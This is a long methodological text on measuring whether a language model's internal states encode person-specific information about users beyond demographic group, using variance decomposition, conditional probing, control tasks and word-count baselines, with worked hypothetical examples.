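Each swap concerns one detail. To get a single score for how much the states vary between people of the same group, a researcher can invent several people in each of several groups, give each person a set of details, and write each profile in several wordings. Let h be one recorded state, m the average of all states, and m_g, m_gp and m_gpw the averages for a group, a person in it and one wording of that person's profile. Then

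h − m = (m_g − m) + (m_gp − m_g) + (m_gpw − m_gp) + (h − m_gpw)

The four bracketed terms are the contributions of group, person within group, wording and noise. If every person has the same number of texts, the average squared lengths of the four terms add up exactly to the total variance. The score is the share of that variance due to person within group.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) applies a three-level version of this split to the states from which models predict the next token. Apart from one degenerate model, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance, the token's identity within its category for 4–13%, and the category for 4–12%. A researcher could adapt this to people by replacing categories with groups, tokens with people and contexts with wordings, and recording every state at the same token.

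The noise term is often zero. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits the variance of test scores in a similar way, notes that no variance is left over when a model generates its answers without random sampling. A model that only reads a fixed text likewise produces the same state each time. Noise appears when the conversation includes replies the model sampled at random, since these differ from run to run.

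In an invented example, a researcher uses several groups of 20 people, with four wordings per person and two runs per wording. The researcher measures how much the averages vary at each level by calculating the sample variance of each number in the state and adding these variances together.

| Level | Variance of the averages | Carried over from the level below | Corrected variance | Share of total |
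|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 6.7 | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 | 6 | 15% |
| Person within group | 14 | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | 8 | 20% |
| Wording within person | 24 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 22 | 55% |
| Noise between runs | 4 | none | 4 | 10% |

The correction in the third column is needed because each person's average comes from only four wordings, so the averages would have a variance of 6 even if the people were identical. Without it, the researcher would report a variance of 14 between people instead of the real 8. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes the same error in studies of model answers and recommends estimating all levels together in a mixed-effects model, which helps most when some people have only a few texts.

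Houghton and colleagues remove this noise in another way. They divide the texts into two halves, estimate each effect in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. A real effect appears in both halves and contributes its squared length, while independent noise averages out to zero. The same method works for a single detail swap, where noise otherwise makes the measured shift too long on average.

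The score also depends on which groups are in the study. Adding teenagers and retirees to a study of people in their thirties would increase the variance between groups and so lower the score below 20%, even if the model distinguished people within each group just as well as before. It therefore helps to also report the person's share of the variance within groups, which is 8 ÷ (8 + 22 + 4), or about 24%.

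A detail may account for little of the variance in a model's internal states and still be easy for a probe to read. In the language models Houghton and colleagues studied, the interaction between word and part of speech accounted for only 2–8% of the variance between tokens. After they removed the average effects of the word and of the part of speech, a probe on one model could still distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

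### Who writes the wordings

If one writer produces every version of the beekeeper's profile and another produces the chess coach's, the writers' habits will be mistaken for differences between the two women. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how large such effects can be. Two language models each rewrote consumer complaints in 36 styles that combined age, education, social class and type of area, and a third model assigned probabilities to possible remedies. Effects of the intended style that appeared with both rewriters accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in these probabilities among versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular paraphrase, the order of the answer options, and noise.

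Each rewriter produced only one version per style, so Priest could not fully separate the quirks of a paraphrase from style effects specific to one complaint and one rewriter. A study of individuals should have at least two writers each write at least two versions of every person's profile.

Someone also has to check that the paraphrases preserve the facts. Two other language models compared a sample of Priest's rewrites with the originals. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, although the instructions were to preserve every fact. In a study of personal details, errors like these would make the variance due to wording look too large.

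### Testing whether a detail is neutral

The design assumes that swapping the detail leaves the group unchanged. *Reading Between the Prompts* gives strong reasons to doubt this. Its six-round conversations use fixed templates, so changing the foods, hobbies or other items in them amounts to a series of detail swaps. Stereotypically Asian items led the probe on Gemma 2 9B to classify almost all users as Asian. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe never classified users as Asian after neutral items, but did so 24.6% of the time after stereotypically Asian ones.

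Stating a person's group does not always keep the model's representation of it fixed. For some combinations of stated group and stereotype, such as those where users said they were white, the probe on Gemma chose the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated group only 24–39%. Changing the hobby in a profile that opens with "I'm a woman in my thirties" can therefore shift the probe's prediction toward another group.

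Conversations about items chosen for having no stereotypical associations, such as bread and watching movies, also affected the probes. After several rounds, the age probes on Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child. Asking the models wouldn't have revealed any of these changes, because when the simulated users asked directly about their own demographics, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

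A researcher can test neutrality by applying group probes to both versions of each text and comparing any change in the scores with the effect of changing the stated group. Suppose replacing "woman" with "man" moves the gender score by 4.0, and replacing pottery with beekeeping moves it by 1.0. Changing the hobby then has a quarter of the effect of changing the gender, so the pair of hobbies is not neutral. The researcher might accept only pairs that stay below a tenth of the group effect on every attribute. Setting this limit in advance is important because a small study can easily fail to find a significant difference between two details that are far from neutral.

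Pairs with opposite leanings only partly solve the problem. If beekeeping moves the state toward "male" and embroidery moves it toward "female", the two effects cancel in an average shift but not in the variance, where both are squared, so they would still raise the score for person within group. Holding the continuous group scores constant as well, as described in the previous section, fixes this.

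### Different cues for the same group

The effect of changing the group is a useful comparison, but the kind of cue can affect a model more than the group it signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how race cues changed three models' advice compared with prompts without a cue. The changes had an average correlation of about 0.66 for two different kinds of cue to the same race, such as a name and a dialect, and about 0.98 for the same kind of cue to two different races. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, and the difference between those gaps was statistically clear.

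*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues. These correlations use the answers themselves, not their changes from a baseline, so differences between questions push them up. For example, a question about a surgeon's salary gets a higher answer than one about a cashier's, whatever the cue. The high correlations therefore don't necessarily contradict the results above.

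How often they found significant group differences also varied widely by cue. They found them in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute when the user stated the attribute, in nine when the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, and in one when a name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

Both studies examined answers, so it would take a new experiment to show whether internal states vary as much from cue to cue. Until then, it is safer to measure the group change with several cues and report the range. For example, the beekeeping shift might be half as long as the shift from an explicit statement of gender but several times as long as the shift from a first name.

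Paraphrases should keep the dialect and level of formality unchanged, because wording can evidently affect a model even when it makes no measurable prediction about the user's group. OLMo 2 7B never predicted that a user was Black from African American English, yet its advice showed larger racial gaps with this cue than the other two models' advice did.

### Changed words and changed people

The distance between two internal states depends partly on which words the two texts share. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of the words but had a different meaning. At every depth, some sentences were closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase, though this was less common in later layers. Even models trained to judge similarity of meaning struggled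 when only an attribute or a relation had changed. Raw distance can therefore be larger for a heavy rewording than for a one-word change that makes the text describe a different person.

One way to control for vocabulary is to keep the same words but change who they apply to. For example, a researcher can compare "My hobby is beekeeping and my sister's is pottery" with "My hobby is pottery and my sister's is beekeeping". The two sentences contain the same words, so a difference in the later states can't come from vocabulary. It could still come from word order, because the hobby mentioned last may affect those states more, so the researcher should also write both versions with the sister first. A difference that remains with either person first would show that the state links the hobby to the user.

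A larger distance between states also doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference in behavior. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *PersonaManifold* with about 2,000 personas that models had to play. They chose sets of three personas in which the second behaved much more like the first than the third did. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance between states identified the more similar persona 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring distance along a path through neighboring personas raised this to 68.2%. Nobody has shown that the same holds for states about users, but the modest scores are a reason not to assume that a large shift in state means a big change in how the model treats someone.

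Finally, a successful swap shows that the model's state is sensitive to beekeeping, but the state may encode it as an isolated fact, without the model combining it with the canal boat and everything else she has mentioned into a picture of one person. The swap also doesn't show that the model uses the detail. Even swaps of demographic identity often barely change a model's answers, and a causal test would have to insert the states from one version into a run on the other.

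## Conditional probing

Conditional probing measures how much a model's internal states improve predictions about each person beyond what group attributes already predict. Researchers who study real users need this kind of measure because they have to work with the conversations as they are. They can't turn a beekeeper into a potter and leave the rest of her life unchanged. The method comes from research on grammar in language models, so applying it to people takes some adaptation.

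### Information for a limited reader

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages. An encrypted message carries as much mutual information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, because such a reader could decrypt it, but the message is nearly useless to anyone else.

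Internal states have the same problem. By the data-processing inequality, they can't carry more mutual information about the user than the text does, even if the model has turned a vague hint in the text into something a linear probe can decode.

Usable information, also called V-information, takes the reader's limits into account. The researcher first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f sees X and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one quarter costs 2. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

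Ent_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y|X)

Ent_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = Ent_V(Y) − Ent_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical target, with Gaussian error of fixed variance, it equals R² (the share of variance explained) times the target's variance. V-information can't be negative, because V must include predictors that ignore X. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when someone processes X, for example by decrypting a message.

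Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of estimates from a finite sample. For typical families, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for more complex families. This favors simple probes in a study with a few hundred people.

### Adding the state to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend this to a reader who already knows something, the baseline B. They train one probe on [B;0], which is the baseline followed by zeros where the state would go, and another on [B;H], the baseline followed by the state. The difference between their losses on held-out data estimates the usable information that H adds:

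I_V(H→T|B) = Ent_V(T|B) − Ent_V(T|B,H)

T is the target. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, so a probe trained on B alone would work equally well.

A common alternative is to train one probe on B and another on H, then subtract one score from the other. This can miss new information entirely. Suppose people choose between pottery and chess, each offered in the daytime and the evening, and all four courses are equally popular. Retired people always choose the daytime and working people the evening. B includes whether someone is retired, while H reveals whether they prefer pottery or chess but not whether they are retired. Each probe can narrow the four courses to two, so the difference in scores is zero, even though B and H together identify the course.

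| What the probe sees | Courses still possible | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Age band | 2 | 1 |
| Internal state | 2 | 1 |
| Age band and internal state | 1 | 0 |

Conditional probing compares the loss with the age band alone (1 bit) to the loss with both the age band and the state (0 bits), so it measures the full bit that the state adds. Subtracting the separate scores gives 0, because the age band and the state each provide 1 bit. If the state revealed the preference less reliably, subtraction would give a negative number.

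Hewitt and colleagues reached different conclusions with subtraction and conditional probing when they studied RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They predicted each word's part of speech and used the word's vector before any context as the baseline. With subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, they found that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information that depends on context lasts into deeper layers. The two methods led to the same conclusions for sentiment and the names of people and places.

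### Predicting a person's answer

To apply this to people, a researcher puts the control set, including any typicality scores, in B. H is the model's state from a person's conversation, and T is the person's answer to a question asked elsewhere, such as whether a joke is offensive. If the study pools several questions, B must also identify the question. The probe also needs separate weights for each question, because someone who cares about politeness may object to a rude joke but approve of a formal letter.

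B might contain 20 numbers, while H contains 2,880 in GPT-OSS 20B. With only a few hundred people, the probe on [B;H] can fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new people than the probe on B. The estimated gain is then negative, although the true gain can't be. Compressing H or penalizing large weights helps, but the penalty should not apply to the weights on B. Otherwise it weakens the baseline probe, and the estimated gain from H includes group information that B already contains.

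In a hypothetical study, each person answers one yes-or-no question and the answers split evenly, so predicting without any information about the person gives a loss of 1 bit per answer. With B alone, the loss on new people is 0.95 bits per answer. Adding H reduces it to 0.80, a gain of 0.15 bits.

This is a noticeable improvement. For a calibrated probe that is equally confident about everyone, reducing the loss from 0.95 to 0.80 bits corresponds to raising accuracy from 63% to 76%. The estimate of this 0.15-bit gain is more precise when the probe is tested on more people. If the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27 bits with 100 test people and from 0.11 to 0.19 with 1,000.

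A reliable gain of 0.15 bits means that a simple probe predicts people's answers better from the state and the listed attributes together than from the attributes alone. The gain could still come from a group attribute that B leaves out, such as religion. It is also an average across people, so it could come entirely from a fifth of them, with a gain of 0.75 bits each.

The gains from 20 such questions also don't simply add up to 3 bits toward identifying someone, because one trait, such as prudishness, may influence all the answers. A simple count of the words in the conversation might also predict the answers as well as the probe does, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with predictions from simple inputs and from the full input.

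### Group information that the baseline probe misses

Some of the gain can be group information even when B lists every relevant attribute. Suppose young women and older men find a joke offensive, while older women and young men don't, and all four groups are equally large. Age and gender together determine who is offended. But a linear probe adds a score for age to a score for gender, and no such sum can separate those who are offended from those who aren't. The best linear probe on B therefore gives everyone a 50% probability of being offended, which is a loss of 1 bit.

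If one number in the model's state is high for young women and older men, the probe on [B;H] predicts every label correctly. The measured gain is 1 bit, although the state contains nothing about any individual beyond demographic attributes and the true I(H;T|B) is 0.

Giving B a separate entry for each combination of attributes solves this, because even a linear probe can then learn each combination's answer rate. Apart from estimation error, the gain then can't exceed I(H;T|G). The gain is therefore a lower bound on residual specificity, provided that the conversation and the answer are related only through the person and their group. If there are too many combinations for this, a more flexible predictor, such as a set of small decision trees, can learn the rates from the separate attributes, but both probes need the same flexibility.

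### Other ways to hold the group constant

Conditional probing leaves the group information in the state and gives the probe the group attributes separately. Researchers often try to remove the group information instead. Much of the experience with removing it comes from brain decoding, in which a classifier predicts something about a person from a brain scan.

In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. An equivalent study of a language model's users would predict each person's answer from the model's internal state while controlling for a group attribute.

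They first tried matching, discarding people until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly. This removed 40–46% of the sample. Many predictions became better, although losing the help of brain size should have made them worse. In a simulated dataset that they picked to make the effect visible, the score rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The procedure had mostly discarded the hard cases. The classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong, but only 20% of those that remained.

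A study of users would have the same bias if it dropped people until age no longer correlated with their answers. Selecting people by group attributes alone, such as keeping every woman in her thirties from one region, avoids this bias but may leave too few people in each group to train a probe.

Balanced groups can also mislead. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach* that traditional experimental designs can be incompatible with cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on the rest. Suppose five people in a group of ten said yes and five said no. Whichever person is left out for testing, most of the other nine gave the opposite answer. A probe that has learned only the more common answer will therefore be wrong every time. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on control data and simulated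 data to reveal such errors.

Regression is the most common method. For each number in the state, researchers fit a linear model that predicts it from the group attributes, and then subtract the prediction. When Snoek and colleagues did this once for the whole dataset, many of the classifier's scores fell significantly below chance. The subtraction had pushed the correlations between brain features and gender closer to zero than they would be by chance. A feature that correlates positively with gender in the training set then tends to correlate negatively in the test set, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. They solved the problem by fitting the regression on the training set only and then applying it to everyone.

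Even then, the regression removes only linear traces of the group, and a nonlinear probe could pick up the rest. The regression can also add group information. In an extreme test on bank customer data, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023, *Confound-leakage*) regressed the target itself out of the features. This should have lowered a decision tree's AUC, but the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information about the target, it still rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

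For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and the regression subtracts 0.31 for women and 0.29 for men. Women then have values of −0.31 or 0.69 and men have −0.29 or 0.71, so a decision tree can tell them apart by the decimals. The values in a model's state vary more smoothly, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage in continuous features with unusual distributions. The linear classifier in their tests did worse after the regression, as it should.

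The closest case to users' conversations involves recorded speech. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) regressed sex, age and education out of 264 speech features from 231 people and used what remained to predict 66 cognitive test scores. Only two scores had an R² above 0.1. Both were easier to predict with the regression than without it, which Kuhles and colleagues interpret as leakage. One had an R² of 0.26, but a fifth of the runs with shuffled speech features did at least as well.

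Leakage of this kind gives a conditional probe little advantage over the baseline probe, because the baseline already has the group attributes. Snoek and colleagues object to using a confound as an additional predictor because the overall score then mixes information from the confound with information from the other predictors. Conditional probing avoids this problem by subtracting the baseline probe's score.

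Researchers can also regress the group attributes out of the answers and leave the states unchanged. This can hide person-specific information. If a number in the state is the sum of a group part and a personal part, the probe can't separate them without the group attributes, which it no longer has. The adjusted answers also aren't simply yes or no, so the loss in bits per answer isn't meaningful.

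Another method removes the directions that encode demographic groups. For example, a researcher trains a gender probe and subtracts from each state its component along the probe's direction. Gender may still be encoded along another direction or in a nonlinear pattern, so the researcher has to check with a new probe. The subtraction also deletes information about any personal trait that the model represents along the same direction.

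### New texts or new people

When a study has several conversations from each person, researchers can test a probe on new texts by the same people or on new people. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier trained on nine recordings of each person can label the tenth perfectly by recognizing whose speed it is, but on a new person it does about as well as guessing.

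They found a similar gap when a classifier used smartphone data to recognize six activities, such as walking and sitting. With data from two people, splitting by recording gave an error rate of 2%, and splitting by person gave 27%. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on a split by recording identified every participant correctly.

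The beekeeper's opinion of the joke is the same in all her conversations. If some of them are in the training data, the probe can learn to associate talk of hives with her answer, and so predict it in her other conversations without any general connection between the model's internal state and people's sense of humor. Splitting the data by person instead of by conversation prevents this, because it keeps all her conversations in either the training set or the test set.

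| Split | Test data | What a gain over B shows |
|---|---|---|
| By text | New conversations by people in the training data | The states distinguish these people within their groups |
| By person | Conversations by people absent from training | The states encode something that predicts the answer in other people too |

Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting data by person when a model will diagnose new patients, and by time when it will predict the future state of known ones. Reporting both makes sense for person-specific information. If the gain were 0.60 bits on new texts from known people and 0.15 bits on new people, most of the 0.60 would come from recognizing individuals. That would be evidence that the states contain person-specific information, but not that they encode what people think of jokes.

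Training and test data can also share material, so parts of one conversation should never be split between them, and neither should versions of one prepared prompt. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 academic introductions as British or Chinese authors. A probe on its states identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy. Because all the texts came from 45 prompt templates, the researchers also trained probes on one family of templates and tested them on another.

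Researchers must also use only the people in the training set to choose a layer and to decide how to compress the states. A researcher who tries all 24 layers on the people in the test set and reports the best one will overstate the gain.

### Control tasks for people

Even on new data, a high score can reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Since no grammatical rule produces these labels, a probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

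| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the meaningless task. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

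*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in selectivity. The paper's method scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests indicated that the method itself learned little. Memorizing random labels requires recognizing the word, and the states encode which word it is, so a high control score can come from the states as well as from the probe.

For people, the equivalent control task gives each person a random answer and keeps it the same in all their conversations. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, did this with voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. They shuffled the diagnoses between people and split the data by recording. The classifier predicted the shuffled diagnoses with an AUC of around 0.95, and it did no better with the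 real ones. With recordings of finger tapping, it did better with the real diagnoses than with the shuffled ones.

A probe can get a high control score on new texts from the same people only by telling those people apart, which is itself a finding in a study of individuals. But a high score also undermines any claim that the states encode the answer itself. If the data are split by person, the score should be at chance, because nothing can reveal a random label for someone new. A score above chance would mean that the training set included data from the test people.

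A second kind of shuffle keeps the relationship between group and answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a template. It studied reasoning steps, where a state's position in the chain of reasoning could reveal its label, so it shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

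To adapt this to people, a researcher shuffles the answers among people with the same group attributes. This keeps B as predictive as before but removes any connection between H and the answers beyond the group. After each shuffle, the researcher retrains both probes and records the gain. If 1,000 shuffles almost never produce a gain above 0.03 bits, a gain of 0.15 bits on the unshuffled answers is unlikely to come from overfitting or from group information that the baseline probe missed. The test can't be applied to people with a unique combination of attributes, because they have nobody to swap answers with.

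### Counting the cost of learning

Researchers can measure how much data a probe needs to learn the task, instead of choosing a probe small enough to be selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice wants to send a list of labels in as few bits as possible to Bob, who already has the model's internal states. If the states make the labels easy to predict, Alice needs to send little more than corrections.

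In their online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on the earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. Another version directly includes the description of the probe's weights in the code length, and it gave similar results.

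Code length distinguishes real labels from random ones where accuracy does not. In ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. In the layer below, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was still longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

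Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers can combine conditional probing with description length. For people, each block should consist of new people, so that the probe can't save bits by recognizing someone from an earlier block. In an invented study with 1,000 people and one yes-or-no answer each, the costs might be:

| People in the block | People already sent | Cost with B (bits) | Cost with B and H (bits) |
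|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 192 | 180 |
| 600 | 400 | 570 | 492 |
| Total | | 959 | 877 |

Adding the state saves 82 bits in total, or about 0.08 bits per person. After training on all 1,000 people, the same probes might show a gain of 0.15 bits per person on new people. The online code gives a lower figure because it includes the early blocks, when the probe on [B;H] had too few examples and did worse than the baseline. Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, regardless of how many people it would take to find it.

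## What the text alone already gives away

By the data-processing inequality, a model's internal state can't contain more information about a person than the conversation does. With X for the full text,

I(H;P|G) ≤ I(X;P|G)

Any clues about the person have to be in the text, because the model's general knowledge is the same in every conversation. That knowledge may help the model interpret the clues.

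A model's internal states usually contain the same information as the text it has read. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that if no two texts produce the same states, a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the states. The paper assumes that this condition holds for BERT, a language model from 2018. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the kind of model behind chatbots, different texts produce different states at the last token with probability one under standard training. Exceptions can arise from choices such as quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same state. Given the states at every token, the paper's method also reconstructed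 the exact text by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed state.

The proof also covers untrained models with random weights, so residual specificity, taken literally, measures only the conversations. Models can differ in how easy the information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for text recovery, which has a single correct answer that may be hard to compute.

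Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this ease of extraction. They compared BERT's states with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's states revealed more than fastText's vectors about a word's part of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most 12%. A probe on BERT alone would have scored well on both tasks, but most of its score would have come from the words themselves.

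### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg places each probe score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a declared simple description of the input, O, allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input, X, allows. For a numerical target T,

floor = 1 − (average of Var(T|O)) / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − (average of Var(T|X)) / Var(T)

Var(T|O) is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows O. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

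U = (R²(H) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the simple description, and one with U = 1 extracts everything the input supports.

When O consists of word or letter counts, it in principle holds much of the text's information. The floor is then the score of an ordinary classifier trained on those counts, using the same training data as the probe. Any probe score above that floor reflects what the language model's training or computation adds.

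Published probes on the largest Llama 2 model predict where in the world a named place is with an R² of 0.91. Counts of short letter sequences in the names reach 0.61. If the highest achievable R² is taken to be 1, the probe closes 77% of the gap between the letter counts and that ceiling. For places within New York City, the letter counts reach 0.33 and the same model's probe reaches 0.36, a difference within the margin of error of the letter-count score. The New York result therefore provides no evidence that the model has an internal map of the city.

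Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose the target depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, such as the beekeeper's sense of humor, which the model has to infer from the conversation. If the target barely depends on Z, the floor rises to the ceiling. Age predicts whether people are retired almost regardless of their humor. If the conversation reveals little about Z, the ceiling falls to the floor. Someone's opinion of a joke may depend heavily on their humor, but a chat about a coffee stain hardly reveals it. Garg proves a bound for each case:

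headroom ≤ (average of L² Var(Z|O)) / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² I(X;Z|O) / (2 Var(T))

L is the most T can change per unit of Z, and M is the most it can change across all values of Z. The mutual information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When either bound is close to zero, even a perfect internal state would score about as well as the simple description, so a low score is not evidence against the model.

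### Demographic probes compared with word counts

Garg also reanalyzed the best-known probes for user attributes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained these linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by role-playing users with an assigned attribute. The instructions for a male user included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

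Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", after the user's last message and used the model's state at the final token of that sentence. For control probes, which they designed for steering the model, they used the state at the final token of the user's message.

Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations, using only weighted counts of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

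| Attribute | Text counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the interval for the counts, and every control probe's accuracy is below that of the counts. Counts from the user's messages alone were about as accurate, at 0.91 to 0.98. This leaves so little room for improvement that U is unstable, ranging from −1.17 to 0.27, so Garg compares the raw accuracies instead.

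Chen and colleagues cited the general rise in accuracy with layer depth as evidence that their probes do more than pick up the raw text. But the final token of the added sentence is the same in every conversation, so information about the user can reach it only through attention. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the model only carried telltale words forward.

The counts did worse when Garg trained them on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status (there were no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education). Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This is plausible for socioeconomic status, where counts trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.97. For gender they reached only 0.77, almost the same as when they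 were trained on GPT-3.5's, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations seem to reveal less about gender.

The published accuracies can't establish that the model infers its user's attributes, because word counts do as well in the reanalysis. The model may still infer them, since the conversations were meant to reveal the attributes and word counts would do well either way. Testing the probes under the same change of source would be more informative. If a gender probe stayed at 0.94 where word counts fell to 0.76, wording alone would be an unlikely explanation for the probe's accuracy.

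Chen and colleagues also steered the model along the control probes' directions, which changed its answers as intended for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Word counts can't explain that, so these directions do affect the model's answers.

They also tested the probes on 19 real users, and after six turns the average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%. But all 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age category and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have averaged at least 82%. This shows that 78% means little without a baseline, although the comparison is unfair to the probes, which had no information about the makeup of the sample.

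### A floor and a ceiling for individuals

To adapt the scale to individuals, a researcher can predict an answer that each person gave outside the conversation. The floor uses the group attributes, and whether it should also use the surface wording of the conversation depends on the question. If the beekeeper mentions her hives, that is person-specific information even though a word count can detect it. With a floor based only on the group attributes, the comparison therefore tests whether a simple reader can extract person-specific information from the state. Adding the wording to the floor tests whether the state makes anything available that a word count misses.

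Garg recommends reporting several nested floors, because the choice of floor can change the conclusion. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a probe for the color of each square recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square's position and the move number. The probe recovered only 45% of the headroom when the floor also included which player had placed each disc.

The group attributes usually come from a questionnaire, and the conversation may not reveal all of them. A probe given only the state could then score below the floor just because it lacks the person's age. The probe should therefore take both O and H as input, as in conditional probing, and R²(O,H) replaces R²(H) in the formula for U.

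Nobody can calculate the exact ceiling on prediction accuracy for real people. The best substitute is an estimate from a strong model, such as a current language model that learns to predict a person's answer from their group attributes and the whole conversation. Researchers should test this model on the same new people as the probe. If the probe predicts more accurately, the estimated ceiling is too low.

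### How consistently people answer

Even a perfect reader would make mistakes, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves and repeated 88 questions in the last wave, a few weeks after the participants had first answered them. They also had language models predict the original answers from the rest of each person's survey record. A prediction scores 100% if it matches the answer and 0% if it is as far away as the scale allows. The averages over 17 tasks were:

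| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.17% |
| Language model with the person's record | 71.72% |
| The person's own later answer | 81.72% |

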